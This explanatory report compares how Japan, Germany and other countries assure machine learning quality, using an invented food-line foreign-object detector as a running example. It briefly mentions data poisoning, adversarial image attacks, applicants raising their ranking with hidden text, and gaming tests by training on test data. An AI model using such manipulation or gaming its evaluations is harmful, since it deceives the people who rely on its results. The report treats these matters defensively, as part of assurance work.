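# How Japan, Germany, the UK, the US and China Assure the Quality of Machine Learning

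## What do quality management and assurance mean for machine learning?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a training program derives a rule from examples that developers collect, instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. Hospitals, banks, factories and government offices run machine learning systems, and each had to decide whether a system was good enough to use. Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and China have published methods for making that decision. The methods differ in what people examine and in how much is left to their judgement.

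All of them involve quality management and assurance. Quality management means setting requirements for a product and organising work so that the product meets them. Assurance means giving someone other than the builder justified confidence in a claim about a system. A company that makes inspection machines for food factories does quality management when it decides how many glass fragments its machine may miss, then designs and tests the machine accordingly. The factory that buys the machine and the supermarket that buys the food need assurance because they didn't see this work.

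Engineers have well-tried ways of doing both for ordinary software. Only some of these carry over to machine learning.

### From written rules to learned ones

For an older machine that detects foreign objects in bags of frozen vegetables, a programmer might write a rule such as "reject any bag in which the X-ray image has a spot darker than this value". A tester can check the code against that specification by feeding in one image with a spot slightly darker than the limit and another with a spot slightly lighter. If the machine gives the wrong answer, the program has a bug, and someone can find the faulty line of code and correct it. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) treats this as the normal case in its *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2022), where an ordinary software component has to meet its design specification because the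 designers of the whole system have already dealt with most of what its users need.

Some products are hard to inspect with fixed, quantitative rules of this kind, which is one reason 善甫 and 石田 turned to a learned detector in *既存の食品加工・検査ラインに組み込み可能な AI 異常検知システムの実装*, a Japanese technical paper on fitting AI inspection into existing food lines. The software company BrainPad, the food maker Kewpie and AIST worked on a similar problem from 2020 to 2022. They developed a method that finds misshapen pieces of an ingredient even when their colour is very close to that of good pieces, according to NARO's *低価格・高精度・高速食品原料外観・内部ＡＩ検査装置の研究開発* (2023), a project summary from Japan's agriculture and food research organisation. The difference between such a piece and a good one is hard to write in code, but developers can collect thousands of photographs, label each one "good" or "bad", and train a model on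 them.

The part of the program that decides whether to reject a bag is a large set of numbers produced by training, and no specification lists the right values for a tester to check. *Construction of a quality model for machine learning systems* (Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues, 2021) traces this difficulty to the use of machine learning for tasks whose expected solution is hard to formalise. Testers therefore often lack a "test oracle", a ready source of right answers to compare with the program's output. The label can serve as the oracle for a photograph that somebody has labelled, but there is no oracle for the bags that will come down the line next month.

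Learned behaviour is also harder to predict and repair than written code. Siebert and colleagues explain that a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output, and that a model's behaviour is uncertain on inputs unlike its training data. A programmer can usually correct one rule without affecting the others, but retraining the detector to find pebbles it misses among green beans may make it worse at finding them among peas.

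AIST also points out that a programmer who writes rules by hand has to think through the conditions in which the program will run, since each condition needs its own code. Training lets developers skip that analysis, which is much of its appeal. But engineers also noticed risks during the analysis, so AIST wants developers to do it deliberately at the start of the project.

Randomness is only part of what makes machine learning hard to test. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, justifies separate quality models for AI partly on the grounds that AI systems do not always give the same output for the same input. That is true of many chatbots. But an image detector can be entirely repeatable once its developers stop training it, and this does not make it easier to test, because there is still no specification that settles which answers are right.

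The quality of a machine learning system is a matter of degree rather than pass or fail. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), a draft European standard on AI quality, includes a note that machine learning systems do not usually give correct results in all observed circumstances. One missed pebble therefore doesn't prove that the detector has a bug in the old sense. The useful questions are how often the detector misses objects, which ones it misses, and whether those misses are acceptable.

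Engineers use verification to check whether a system meets its stated requirements, and validation to check whether it does the job its users need in the place where they will use it. Suppose a detector is required to find 99% of glass, metal and hard plastic fragments, and does so on the test photographs. It has passed verification, but it will fail validation if most of what turns up on the users' production line is snail shells. With learned components the two checks overlap, because the developers' choice of photographs determines both what the detector learns and what the test measures.

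### Quality and risk

AIST's *生成 AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2025), a guideline on quality management for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), distinguishes quality from risk in a footnote. Quality is roughly how far a system meets its requirements. Risk, in engineering, concerns bad outcomes, and engineers estimate it as probability multiplied by severity. A system can therefore meet its requirements and still do harm, and AIST observes that people who work on quality give this little thought. Conversely, requirements usually cover usefulness, but few engineers would count a lack of usefulness as a risk.

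In an invented example, a line packs 100,000 bags a day, and one bag in 10,000 contains a foreign object, which makes ten bags. The detector finds 99% of them, so it misses about one bag every ten days. A worker at the end of the line catches half of those, so about one contaminated bag reaches the shops every twenty days. The risk that remains after all planned safeguards are in place is called the residual risk. It is more serious if the object is a splinter of glass than if it is a scrap of cardboard. If the detector also wrongly rejects one good bag in 200, the factory throws away about 500 bags of sound food a day. This is an expensive quality problem, but it doesn't endanger customers.

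Whether one bag in twenty days is acceptable depends on risk tolerance, the amount of residual risk that an organisation or authority is willing to accept. Someone has to choose that amount, because it cannot be calculated.

A system that meets its requirements can still cause harm in two ways. First, the requirements may be incomplete, as when nobody thought of snail shells, and better requirements would fix this. One could even call this a quality failure, since the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 counts "generally implied" expectations as requirements, and buyers expect frozen peas to contain no snails. Second, AIST points out that systems can cause harm by working as specified. Its examples are effects on the labour market, widening global inequality and the concentration of markets, which are harder to call quality failures. Similarly, in the food factory, the better the detector,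 the sooner the human inspectors lose their jobs. AIST leaves such effects to the wider governance of society.

AIST's guidance also takes no position on what the requirements should be, and applies once somebody has settled them. Some requirements, such as usefulness and safety, come from the provider's own aims, and others, such as privacy and fairness, come from law or social agreement. Leaving the requirements to others is a reasonable division of labour for engineers, but it means that a statement about quality is only as informative as the requirements it is based on.

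### Four kinds of evidence

A buyer who wants assurance about the detector can look at how the maker runs its business, records of how it built the detector, measurements of what the detector does, and an argument that connects all three. Process assurance is confidence based on how people built and managed a system, while outcome assurance is confidence based on measuring what the finished system does.

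Management processes, such as policies, assigned responsibilities, internal audits and a complaints procedure, are the most general kind of evidence. The best-known standard for them in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which a joint committee of two international standards bodies wrote for any organisation that provides or uses AI (ISO/IEC, 2023). A certificate means that an outside auditor has found that an organisation's policies, objectives and processes for managing AI meet the standard's requirements. It does not certify any AI product, and ISO/IEC (2025) requires certification bodies to state on every certificate that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

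The buyer of the detector can learn from such a certificate that somebody at the maker is responsible for AI risks and that the maker has a procedure for correcting mistakes, but not how many pebbles the machine misses. Each maker also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two certified makers may accept very different miss rates. A certificate need not rest on a record of past operation. The AIQI Consortium, an industry group, advises in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* that a new organisation may be able to seek certification before its business is fully running.

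Development records document where one particular system's data came from, who labelled it, what the developers tried and how they tested the result. They can help expose faults that a test score can hide. If all the photographs of contaminated bags came from one camera on one afternoon, the detector may have learned to recognise that afternoon's lighting, and it will still score well on test photographs from the same batch. Only someone who knows where the photographs came from would suspect a problem. AIST similarly warns that simple numerical evaluation will not reveal the effects of deliberately tampered data, so somebody has to check the sources. One weakness of these records is that the system's builder writes them. Even honest and complete records describe only what people did, and careful work can still produce a poor detector.

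Measuring a system's behaviour is the most direct way to answer the buyer's question. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 25058 (ISO/IEC, 2024) gives detailed advice on how to do this well. Developers should use different data for training, validation and testing, and the validation and testing data should represent real operating conditions. (Validation here has the narrower meaning of comparing candidate models during development.) They should also run field trials if laboratory conditions may differ from those in actual use, and keep measuring on production data after launch. The specification sets no thresholds, on the grounds that these vary with the nature of each system.

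The size of the test limits what even a good measurement can show. If the detector finds all of 300 contaminated test bags, its true miss rate could still be about 1%, because a detector with that miss rate would catch all 300 about one time in twenty. To support a claim of one miss in 10,000 with the same confidence, the tester would need about 30,000 contaminated bags with no misses. The calculation also assumes that the test bags resemble the ones on the line, which can stop being true when the supplier or season changes.

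An argument connects the other evidence to a claim. When the claim is that a system is safe enough for a stated use, engineers call the structured argument and its evidence a safety case. For the food line, the claim might be that no more than one contaminated bag in twenty days will reach a shop. The test results support the part about the detector's miss rate, and the development records support the assumption that the test photographs resemble the real line. The management processes give some reason to think that staff will notice if the miss rate rises. Setting out the argument this way shows that it also depends on the worker at the end of the line catching half of what the detector misses, and nobody has measured how much the worker catches.

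An argument is mainly useful for finding such gaps. However, it adds no new facts, and a fluent writer can make weak evidence look strong, so its value depends on readers who are able and willing to challenge it.

### The five countries' documents

Each country's main document uses a different mixture of this evidence. Japan has two main documents. The older, AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023), is now in its fourth edition and covers systems that classify or predict. The latest edition in English is the third, and the web page for AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* lists a translation of the fourth as still to come. The newer document, the 2025 guideline on generative AI, covers systems built on a foundation model (a model trained on broad data that others adapt to many uses) but not the foundation model itself.

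In Germany, the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS), a research institute, published the *AI Assessment Catalog*. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published an *Introduction to AI Assurance*. In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023, and is revising it, according to NIST's current web page for the framework. China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets basic security requirements for generative AI services.

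None of these documents is a law, though the Chinese standard supports binding rules and Germany is subject to the European Union's AI Act.

| Country | Document | Issuer | Date | Legal force | What is assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline, 4th edition | AIST | December 2023 | Non-binding | A machine learning component within a larger system |
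| Japan | Generative AI Quality Management Guideline, 1st edition | AIST | May 2025 | Non-binding | A system built on a foundation model |
| Germany | AI Assessment Catalog | Fraunhofer IAIS | 2021 (English version 2023) | Voluntary | A finished AI application |
| UK | Introduction to AI Assurance | DSIT | February 2024 | Guidance | A system, its data or the organisation behind it, depending on the claim |
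| US | AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | NIST | January 2023 | Voluntary | An organisation's handling of AI risks |
| China | GB/T 45654-2025 | State standardisation authorities | April 2025, in effect from November 2025 | Recommended standard that supports binding rules on public services | A generative AI service, including its training data and outputs |

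## How does Japan turn a quality goal into development work?

AIST starts with the people who use the finished product and works back to the training data. Quality in use is what the whole system should achieve, which in the frozen-vegetable factory means that the inspection line keeps foreign objects out of the shops without wasting too much good food. The learned detector is one component of that line, along with the X-ray machine, the arm that pushes bags off the belt and the worker at the end. The detector's external quality is what it must contribute to the line, which is to recognise glass, metal and hard plastic in every vegetable the factory packs, in every season. Its internal quality consists of properties that developers can check or build in while they work, such as whether the training photographs include glass among sweetcorn.

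Developers set goals for quality in use first, then external quality, then internal quality, and they reach them in the reverse order. Better internal quality brings the detector up to the required external quality, which in turn gives the line its quality in use. AIST leaves quality in use to each project, because a car and a stock-trading service have such different needs. It grades external quality in levels and sets development tasks for each level.

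The 2022 English edition covers three external qualities. Risk avoidance means keeping harmful outputs rare, and AIST's examples include foreign objects that a food-line detector misses. AI performance means being useful on average, so the 500 good bags that the factory throws away each day count here. Fairness means not treating people or inputs differently for reasons outside the requirements. Fairness hardly matters for inspecting peas. If a defect detector is especially good at finding one kind of defect, AIST sees no reason to make it worse to match the others. Performance and fairness each have three levels (no target, best effort and mandatory requirement), while risk avoidance has a finer scale.

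### Setting the safety level

The AI safety level (AISL) has seven grades: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Grades 1 to 4 correspond roughly to the four safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, an international standard for control systems that keep equipment safe. IEC 61508 puts all lower risks in a single class with no SIL. AIST split this class into three grades because machine learning often runs in online services and smart devices, where a mistake usually does little harm.

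Developers find the level by asking how severe the harm would be and whether a person could prevent it. The numbers in the table are AISLs.

| Expected harm | Nobody can prevent it | A person monitoring the system can prevent it | A person always checks or operates the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or more deaths | Apply IEC 61508 | Apply IEC 61508 | Apply IEC 61508 |
| Injury with lasting disability | Apply IEC 61508 | 2 | 1 |
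| Serious injury | Apply IEC 61508 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Minor injury | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Minor injury that the victim can easily avoid | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat to a company's survival | (4) | (3) | 2 |
| Serious damage to business operations | (3) | 2 | 1 |
| Considerable, specific financial damage | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Minor loss of profit | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No financial damage | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

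Where the table refers to IEC 61508, developers first analyse the system under that standard, then convert the component's SIL into the AISL with the same number.

Suppose the factory's engineers expect a missed splinter of glass to cut somebody's mouth, a minor injury. If the bags go straight from the detector to the shops, the level is AISL 1. It falls to 0.2 if a worker watches the line and can pull bags off it, and to 0.1 if the worker checks every bag. If the engineers think a swallowed splinter could put someone in hospital, the level is AISL 1 with a worker watching and 0.2 with a worker checking every bag, and sending the bags straight to the shops calls for an IEC 61508 analysis. The engineers also have to consider financial harm. A nationwide recall might seriously damage the business, which means AISL 2 even with a worker watching. AIST tells developers to take the highest level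 that any of their scenarios produces, so the recall could set the detector's target even though customers worry about injury.

The table lowers the required level when a person can intervene, regardless of how often the intervention works. The worker in the example catches only half of what the detector misses, yet the worker's presence lowers the detector from AISL 1 to AISL 0.2, which lets its developers skip the strictest tasks. The engineers have to judge whether halving the risk justifies the lower level, and they would judge better if they put marked bags on the line and counted how many the worker found. The 2022 table also doesn't account for how often a hazard arises. In the fourth edition, AIST lets developers adjust the level after a risk assessment in applications where the SIL itself depends on frequency.

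The detector's level may also be one step below that of the whole system if a conventional program monitors the detector and overrides its bad outputs, and conventional testing shows that this program is good enough. The level can change over time. If a factory has a worker check every bag during the detector's first months and then removes the worker, AIST expects the factory to raise the quality target at the same time.

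### Why no component should carry AISL 3 or 4

AIST does not expect anyone to assign the bracketed levels in the table to a machine learning component. Developers whose analysis leads to AISL 3 or 4 should redesign the whole system so that it depends less on the component. In the fourth edition, AIST presents this as its position for now and leaves criteria for the two levels to future work.

AIST's reason is that it is not practical to strictly guarantee that machine learning will always behave safely. Real systems often get their safety from the ordinary software around the learned component, which works like a safety valve. A factory whose recall risk puts it at AISL 3 could sieve the peas before bagging, ban glass from the packing hall or have a person approve every bag. This human approval lowers the level to AISL 1 without any change to the detector.

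In a worked example that AIST published in 2026, a detector finds people in images from a self-driving car's camera. Missing a person could be fatal, but the detector carries only AISL 1 because it does not make the final decision about safe behaviour. Other subsystems handle emergency stops and evasive manoeuvres. They reduce the risk only if they have another way to detect people, since a braking system that relies on the detector will not stop the car for a person it has missed. The detector's low level therefore depends on the several redundant sensors that the example mentions.

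### Nine internal qualities

Once they know the level, developers work through nine internal qualities. They begin with problem domain analysis, which means listing the conditions that could change what the detector has to do or make it fail, such as the vegetable, the kind of object, the supplier and the season. AIST does not want a complete list, because anyone who could describe every relevant condition could write an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. The difficult part is choosing which conditions people will manage and which they will leave to training. Developers also have to distinguish impossible conditions from rare ones. A system for Tokyo can ignore snow in summer, but it may have to cope with snow in spring even if the collected data contain none.

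Next they design the data. Eight vegetables, six kinds of object, five suppliers and four seasons make 960 combinations, too many to photograph properly. AIST borrows a technique from software testing called pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values must occur together at least once. About 50 well-chosen combinations would achieve this for the factory. They might still miss a dangerous combination of three conditions, such as glass among sweetcorn from one supplier, so developers should use a stricter standard where the risk is severe.

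Two properties of the resulting dataset, coverage and uniformity, conflict with each other. Coverage means having enough examples of each planned combination, and uniformity means that the collection as a whole resembles what the detector will meet. If one bag in 10,000 is contaminated, a perfectly uniform collection would need three million photographs to include 300 contaminated bags. For a safety goal, AIST lets developers include a higher proportion of rare and dangerous cases than occurs in real life. This may worsen average performance, which in the factory could mean that more good bags are thrown away.

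Data adequacy concerns the individual photographs and their labels. If two workers disagree about whether a piece of stalk is a foreign object, developers end up training and testing the detector on inconsistent examples. Developers also check that the data are recent and that nobody has tampered with them.

The remaining four qualities concern the model and its surroundings. Correctness means that the model behaves as intended on the data the developers collected, and stability means that it also does so on other inputs, such as images taken through a dirty lens. Software reliability covers the ordinary programs used to train and run the model. A team may train the detector on large cloud computers and then compress it to run on a small one beside the belt, where calculations can give slightly different results. Upkeep covers changes after launch. AIST notes that industrial users may not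 accept an update that makes a component fail on inputs it used to handle, even if its overall performance improves.

Most of these qualities have three levels of requirements, Lv 1 to Lv 3. As a rule, AISL 0.1 requires Lv 1, AISL 0.2 requires Lv 2 and AISL 1 requires Lv 3.

| Internal quality | Lv 1 | Lv 2 adds | Lv 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem domain analysis | Record the main causes of poor quality | Analyse and document risks across the whole system | Study earlier cases and trace possible failures back to their causes |
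| Data design | Plan cases for the main risks | Use pairwise coverage for the most important risks | Set a coverage standard that suits the use and the severity of the risk |
| Dataset coverage | Sample without bias and check that each case has enough data | Estimate how often each case occurs and compare the data with it | Measure the spread of data within each case |
| Dataset uniformity | Check that risky cases have enough data | Plan the amount of data for each case in advance | (no Lv 3) |
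| Data adequacy | Agree on labelling rules and check sources | Control labelling and look for tampering | Analyse the risks of label design and of contaminated data |
| Model correctness | Prepare a test set and decide in advance how to handle errors | Fix the pass criteria in advance and test on additional data | Test the whole system, especially on risky cases |
| Model stability | Record the methods that help the model cope with new data | Test on slightly altered data | Give a formal guarantee for data outside the datasets |
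| Software reliability | Choose reliable software and record the choice | Test it under conditions like those of actual use | Check it to SIL 1 or higher |
| Upkeep in operation | Plan for deterioration | Monitor results and retest before each update goes live | Block automatic updates that lower quality too far |

The stability requirement at Lv 3 is demanding. It applies from AISL 1 upwards and calls for a formal guarantee, yet in the same passage AIST describes the relevant methods as recent research that developers might use in the future. The 2026 self-driving example is at AISL 1 but has a more modest target. Its detector may be wrong at most 5% of the time under two standard attacks, which make small, calculated changes to the image.

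Developers may assign AISL 2, but the 2022 edition has no complete set of tasks for it, because AIST leaves the extra requirements for AISL 2 to 4 open for all nine qualities. The AISL 1 tasks are not enough for a team at AISL 2, so the team has to work out the rest for itself.

### Why a single test score is not enough

AIST states in a footnote that a single number generally cannot measure external quality satisfactorily. Developers therefore assess a component's internal qualities to show that it has reached its level.

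This makes sense because a detector can miss every snail shell and still score 99% if shells make up 1% of the foreign objects in the test. The score also won't drop if the developers forget a supplier during the analysis, because that supplier's peas will be missing from the test photographs too. Similarly, AIST says that developers who reuse an older model will find it hard to manage its quality sufficiently if they only sample its outputs and don't examine the data behind it.

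The objection is that good inputs may not produce good behaviour. For example, staff might create the contaminated bags for training by opening ordinary bags, dropping in glass and resealing them. The detector might then learn to detect the crease that resealing leaves. The data could still meet every requirement for coverage and labelling, because nobody would have thought to list the crease as a condition.

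Correctness and stability are internal qualities, but they measure what the model does rather than what goes into it. Lv 3 adds tests of the whole system. AIST also concedes that developers often find faults only when they put the system together, and that large systems usually need testing in their real surroundings. The work on data is more convincing as a reason to trust the measurements than as a substitute for them.

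A weakness that is harder to answer is that the AISL determines how thorough the work must be, but not how accurate the detector must be. At Lv 2, developers have to set their pass criteria before they validate the model, but AIST lets them choose the criteria. One detector built to AISL 1 could miss one object in a hundred while another misses one in a thousand, so a buyer who knows the level still has to ask for the miss rate.

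### What the fourth edition added

The Japanese fourth edition of December 2023 keeps the same structure and AISL tables, but AIST added privacy and AI security to the external qualities. Privacy has levels from 0 to 2. At level 1, providers protect personal data when they process it and take organisational measures to comply with the law. Level 2 adds technical measures against re-identifying people. These can be necessary even if the provider never releases its training data, because attackers can sometimes work out from a model whether it was trained on a particular person's record.

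AI security covers attacks that work through the trained model, for example when someone tampers with training photographs so that the detector learns to let certain bags pass. Conventional IT security still covers break-ins to the developers' computers. AIST treats AI security as protection for the other four qualities, so it has no levels of its own, and the levels of those four determine how much of it a system needs.

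More external qualities also mean more conflicts between them. For example, protecting privacy can make a model less accurate or less fair. AIST generally puts the demands of society before those of the business, so a company may have to accept lower performance than it could technically achieve. The number of internal qualities rose from nine to fourteen. The additions include a preliminary analysis of the problem, checks on data and models for particular external qualities, and continuous monitoring and recording during operation.

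AIST's method is mainly for supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers for training. It excludes problems where the builders cannot supply those answers, such as training a program to play a game better than they can.

### Generative and multimodal systems

Foundation models disrupt this way of working because a company that builds a service on one usually cannot tell the model's developer what to do. In the fourth edition, AIST advises such companies to study whatever quality information the developer provides and to close any gap themselves. The May 2025 guideline on generative AI, which addresses this situation, keeps the chain from quality in use to internal quality but moves much of the practical work to the software around the model. If the vegetable factory set up an assistant to answer questions about cleaning procedures, its engineers could not inspect the model's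 training data, but they could make the assistant refuse unrelated questions and cite the manual, and they could protect its logs against alteration. AIST lists measures of this kind in its summary of the guideline.

The 2025 guideline does not cover malicious use in detail. It also gives only a general discussion of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Companies therefore get little guidance from it on either danger.

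In March 2026 AIST published a further guideline on multimodal AI, which handles more than one kind of data. It deals mainly with systems that take in text and still images and produce text. The main difficulty here is agreeing on what counts as a right answer, since people look for different things in the same picture. AIST therefore defines four levels of cross-modal ability, meaning the ability to match words to what an image shows:

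- **Level 1:** recognising whether something is present and what kind of thing it is.
- **Level 2:** attaching properties to the right things, so that a red car beside a white house does not become a red house.
- **Level 3:** describing relations correctly, such as a desk standing to the right of a man.
- **Level 4:** making abstract judgements, such as telling a festival crowd from a riot.

These levels describe how demanding a task is, and they are separate from the AISL, which covers the harm a failure could do. Overlooking a crack in a bridge is a level 1 error, but it may be far more dangerous than a level 4 error in an advertisement. AIST advises developers to require only the levels that the task needs. In its bridge-inspection example, new inspectors mainly need help finding and naming damage, at levels 1 and 2, while a chief engineer also needs the system to relate several signs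 of damage to each other and suggest how urgent repairs are. Where they can, developers should break an abstract judgement down into concrete observations that somebody can check.

In a shopping-site example, AIST has a person add details that a product photograph may not reveal, such as what a shirt is made of. The guideline does not cover autonomous agents that act repeatedly or change things outside the system. It also does not cover security, which AIST postpones to the next edition, though it acknowledges many reports of attacks specific to multimodal systems.

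### Writing quality into a contract

Many companies commission their AI from outside developers. The 2022 edition already divides the tasks between client and developer, and AIST warns developers not to train a model on the client's test data just to pass the test. In March 2026 a working group of the AI Quality Management Initiative at AIST added a quality agreement framework. It is based on the view that nobody can guarantee perfect quality in AI, so the parties should agree on the residual risk in advance and record who is responsible for what.

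The framework consists of two forms, a requirement sheet and an agreement sheet. In the requirement sheet, the parties describe the product, its inputs and outputs, its users, how they will run it and the laws that apply. Their answers determine what goes into the agreement sheet. If the inputs include personal data, for example, the parties have to agree on privacy. The agreement sheet has three layers, for business, functional and technical requirements. For the food line, the business requirement might be that customers find no glass in their peas. The functional requirement would be that the detector rejects bags containing glass, and the technical requirement would specify the test photographs, the method and the highest acceptable miss rate.

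Each item has one status field showing whether the parties have agreed on it and another showing whether the developer has fulfilled it. To mark an item as fulfilled, the parties need evidence and confirmation from both sides. AIST expects them to revise the sheet after trials, after retraining and when conditions change, and to record who approved each revision.

The parties can use the sheet to record the miss rate that the AISL does not specify. In the self-driving example, the detector may miss no more than 0.5% of the most important objects. In a second example, an assistant that answers employees' questions about company rules must keep inappropriate answers below 1% for ordinary questions and below 30% for hostile ones. The 30% limit may be tolerable for an internal tool with no outside connection, but it would be hard to defend for a public chatbot.

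These numbers are examples, and the parties choose their own. The supermarket's customers would not help choose the miss rate for glass, so a completed sheet shows only that the companies involved found the risk acceptable. The working group says the framework needs more detail before businesses can use it, and planned to try it on real or near-real applications during the 2026 financial year.

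## How does Germany audit an AI system?

AIST's guideline is mostly for people who are still building a component. The Fraunhofer catalog, published in English as *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), is for both developers and the auditors who later have to judge a particular application. When the German original came out in July 2021, official bodies had already published many principles for trustworthy AI, but these were often too abstract to check. The catalog is an attempt to turn them into a procedure.

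### From description to verdict

The assessment starts with a profile that describes what the application does, where people will use it and how its parts fit together. For the vegetable detector, the profile would name the eight vegetables, the objects to find, and the parts around the model, such as the X-ray camera and the arm that pushes bags off the belt. Poretschkin and colleagues call these surrounding parts the embedding. The profile must state which use the audit covers, because a detector that is good enough for one factory's peas may not be good enough in another factory.

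The assessor then analyzes protection requirements by considering, for each of six dimensions, how much harm could follow if the application fell short. The questions below illustrate this analysis for two very different applications.

| Dimension | A system that ranks job applications | The vegetable detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Does it rank women below equally qualified men? | Hardly applies |
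| Autonomy and control | Can a recruiter overrule the ranking? | Can the worker stop the belt? |
| Transparency | Can a rejected applicant find out why? | Can an engineer find out why it rejected a bag? |
| Reliability | Does it recognise good candidates? | How many fragments does it miss? |
| Safety and security | Can applicants raise their rank with hidden text? | Could a fault in the system injure somebody? |
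| Data protection | Who can read the applications? | Hardly applies, unless the camera also films workers |

The recruitment system needs strong safeguards for fairness and personal data, while the detector needs them mainly for reliability. The German assessor works out what each dimension requires for the specific application, without a table like AIST's that converts possible harm into a level with set tasks.

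Each dimension contains several risk areas. Reliability has five: performance in standard cases, robustness to difficult inputs, catching the model's errors, estimating how uncertain the model is, and keeping control of changes over time. For each area, the assessor analyses the risks, sets an objective, chooses criteria that would show whether the application meets it, examines the developers' measures, and reaches an overall assessment. The assessor then summarises each dimension and weighs the dimensions against each other.

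### One risk area in detail

Suppose an assessor examines how reliable the detector is in standard cases, meaning ordinary bags seen through a clean lens. The figures in this example are invented. The main risk is that glass reaches a customer, and a lesser risk is wasted food. The objective might therefore be that the detector finds glass fragments in all eight vegetables without rejecting too many good bags.

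That objective is too vague to test, so the engineers propose two criteria. On photographs not used in training, the detector should find at least 99% of fragments and wrongly reject no more than one good bag in 200. The assessor has to decide both whether these criteria are strict enough and whether the detector meets them.

The developers then document their measures under four headings. Under data, they show that the photographs cover every supplier and season. Under the AI component, they explain their choice of model and give the test results. Under embedding, they describe a program that stops the belt when an image is too dark to use. Under operation, they commit to sending marked bags down the line every week and counting how many the detector finds. An assessor can check a dated test log against the photographs, but can do little to verify a statement that the team "tested thoroughly".

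The test set has 600 fragments, 75 for each vegetable, and the detector finds 594 of them, which meets the 99% criterion. But all six fragments it misses are in sweetcorn, a miss rate of 8% for that vegetable. With only 75 sweetcorn fragments in the test, the true miss rate could be anywhere between roughly 3% and 17%.

If the factory packs equal amounts of all eight vegetables, the residual risk is still about one contaminated bag every twenty days. If it packs only sweetcorn for a week, the risk rises to about two bags every five days. The objective covered all eight vegetables, so the detector has arguably missed it despite meeting the criterion. A sensible assessor might accept the detector for the other seven vegetables and ask for a person to check every bag of sweetcorn until the developers have retrained and retested it.

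Measures that improve a system in one dimension can make it worse in another. Checking whether a recruitment system treats ethnic minorities fairly requires knowing which applicants belong to them, but data protection is a reason not to collect that information. A simpler detector might be easier for engineers to understand but miss more glass. An assessor therefore cannot simply add up six separate verdicts, and in the last step considers all six dimensions together.

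### Applications built on foundation models

The catalog predates the boom in chatbots. Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in the Fraunhofer whitepaper *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, extend its method to applications that run on a model someone else built. They still assess the application, and they justify this by comparison with ordinary programming. A team that lets a foundation model write some of its code still has reason to test that code, because testing makes it possible to use code that no one on the team wrote.

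The same reasoning applies to the assistant that answers questions about cleaning procedures at the vegetable factory. Its answers have to be right for the machines in this factory, whichever model produces them. Mock and colleagues likewise hold that conflicts between dimensions should be settled according to the application's purpose, not its technology.

They also have a practical reason for not starting with the model. Engineers who test self-driving cars describe the conditions in which a car must work, such as types of road and weather, and call this description the operational design domain. This lets them search systematically for the car's weak points. Mock and colleagues consider it practically impossible to write such a description for a foundation model, because the possible inputs are too varied. The variety of possible uses also makes it hard to analyse what harm the model might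 do. Developers therefore compare foundation models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. A good benchmark score is a reason to try a model in the cleaning assistant, but it is weak evidence that the assistant will name the right disinfectant.

The whitepaper has six steps:

1. Define what the application should do and where people will use it.
2. Analyse the risks of that use and choose metrics.
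3. Select a foundation model.
4. Select data for development and testing.
5. Develop and test the application.
6. Monitor it in operation.

The choice of model comes third, so the developers already know which failures matter when they compare candidates.

The foundation model's own faults remain. Mock and colleagues ask separately whether the model is trustworthy and whether a service built on it does its job. They expect the first question to be answered only under pressure from regulators or customers, because model providers have so much market power. The EU has since placed duties on providers of general-purpose models. Mock and colleagues consider the second question particularly pressing because developers can build such services so quickly that they may skip quality assurance.

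Testing the application rather than the model works best when the application is much narrower than the model. For example, testers can list most of what cleaners will ask about cleaning machines. But a general office assistant that reads any document and carries out any request has almost as many possible inputs as the model, so testers lose most of the benefit.

### The BSI and the A5 draft

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) worked on auditing cloud services (computing rented over the internet) before it turned to AI. Customers can't inspect a provider's data centre themselves, so BSI wrote a catalogue of criteria called C5. An independent auditor checks the provider against these criteria and writes a report for the customers.

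BSI later added the *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4), which builds on C5 instead of repeating it. For example, C5 requires a provider to manage its risks systematically, and AIC4 requires it to include attacks specific to AI. A customer usually needs both audit reports, because a provider might defend its model well against manipulated inputs but still let someone with a stolen password into its servers. BSI leaves the customer to judge whether the audited level of security is enough for the intended use.

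In the summer of 2026, BSI published a draft of a broader framework, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5), and invited comments until 31 August. According to usd's *A5* (2026), a notice from a German security consultancy, A5 is for providers, operators and anyone else responsible for developing, running or overseeing AI systems. The first criteria form a baseline module that does not depend on the technology or the application, which is nearly the opposite of Fraunhofer's starting point. Criteria that must fit both a chatbot and a vegetable detector cannot include a miss rate for glass, so the baseline is better suited to checking how an organisation manages its systems than how well each one performs.

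BSI has also written criteria for particular sectors. usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* describes one catalogue for AI in finance and another for generative AI in public administration. These more specific criteria could cover some of what a general baseline leaves out.

A5's audit method follows C5's and is based on ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use for assurance work other than audits or reviews of past financial statements. ISAE 3000 governs how auditors plan their work, gather evidence and word their conclusions. The criteria come from a catalogue such as C5 or A5, as ISAE 3000 itself contains no requirements for AI. The auditor can give "reasonable" assurance, which is high but not absolute, or "limited" assurance, which takes less work and supports a weaker conclusion.

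### Whether a control exists and whether it worked

Audits in the C5 tradition come in two types. In a Type 1 audit, the auditor examines whether suitable controls are in place on a certain date. In a Type 2 audit, the auditor also examines whether the controls worked throughout a period, often several months to a year.

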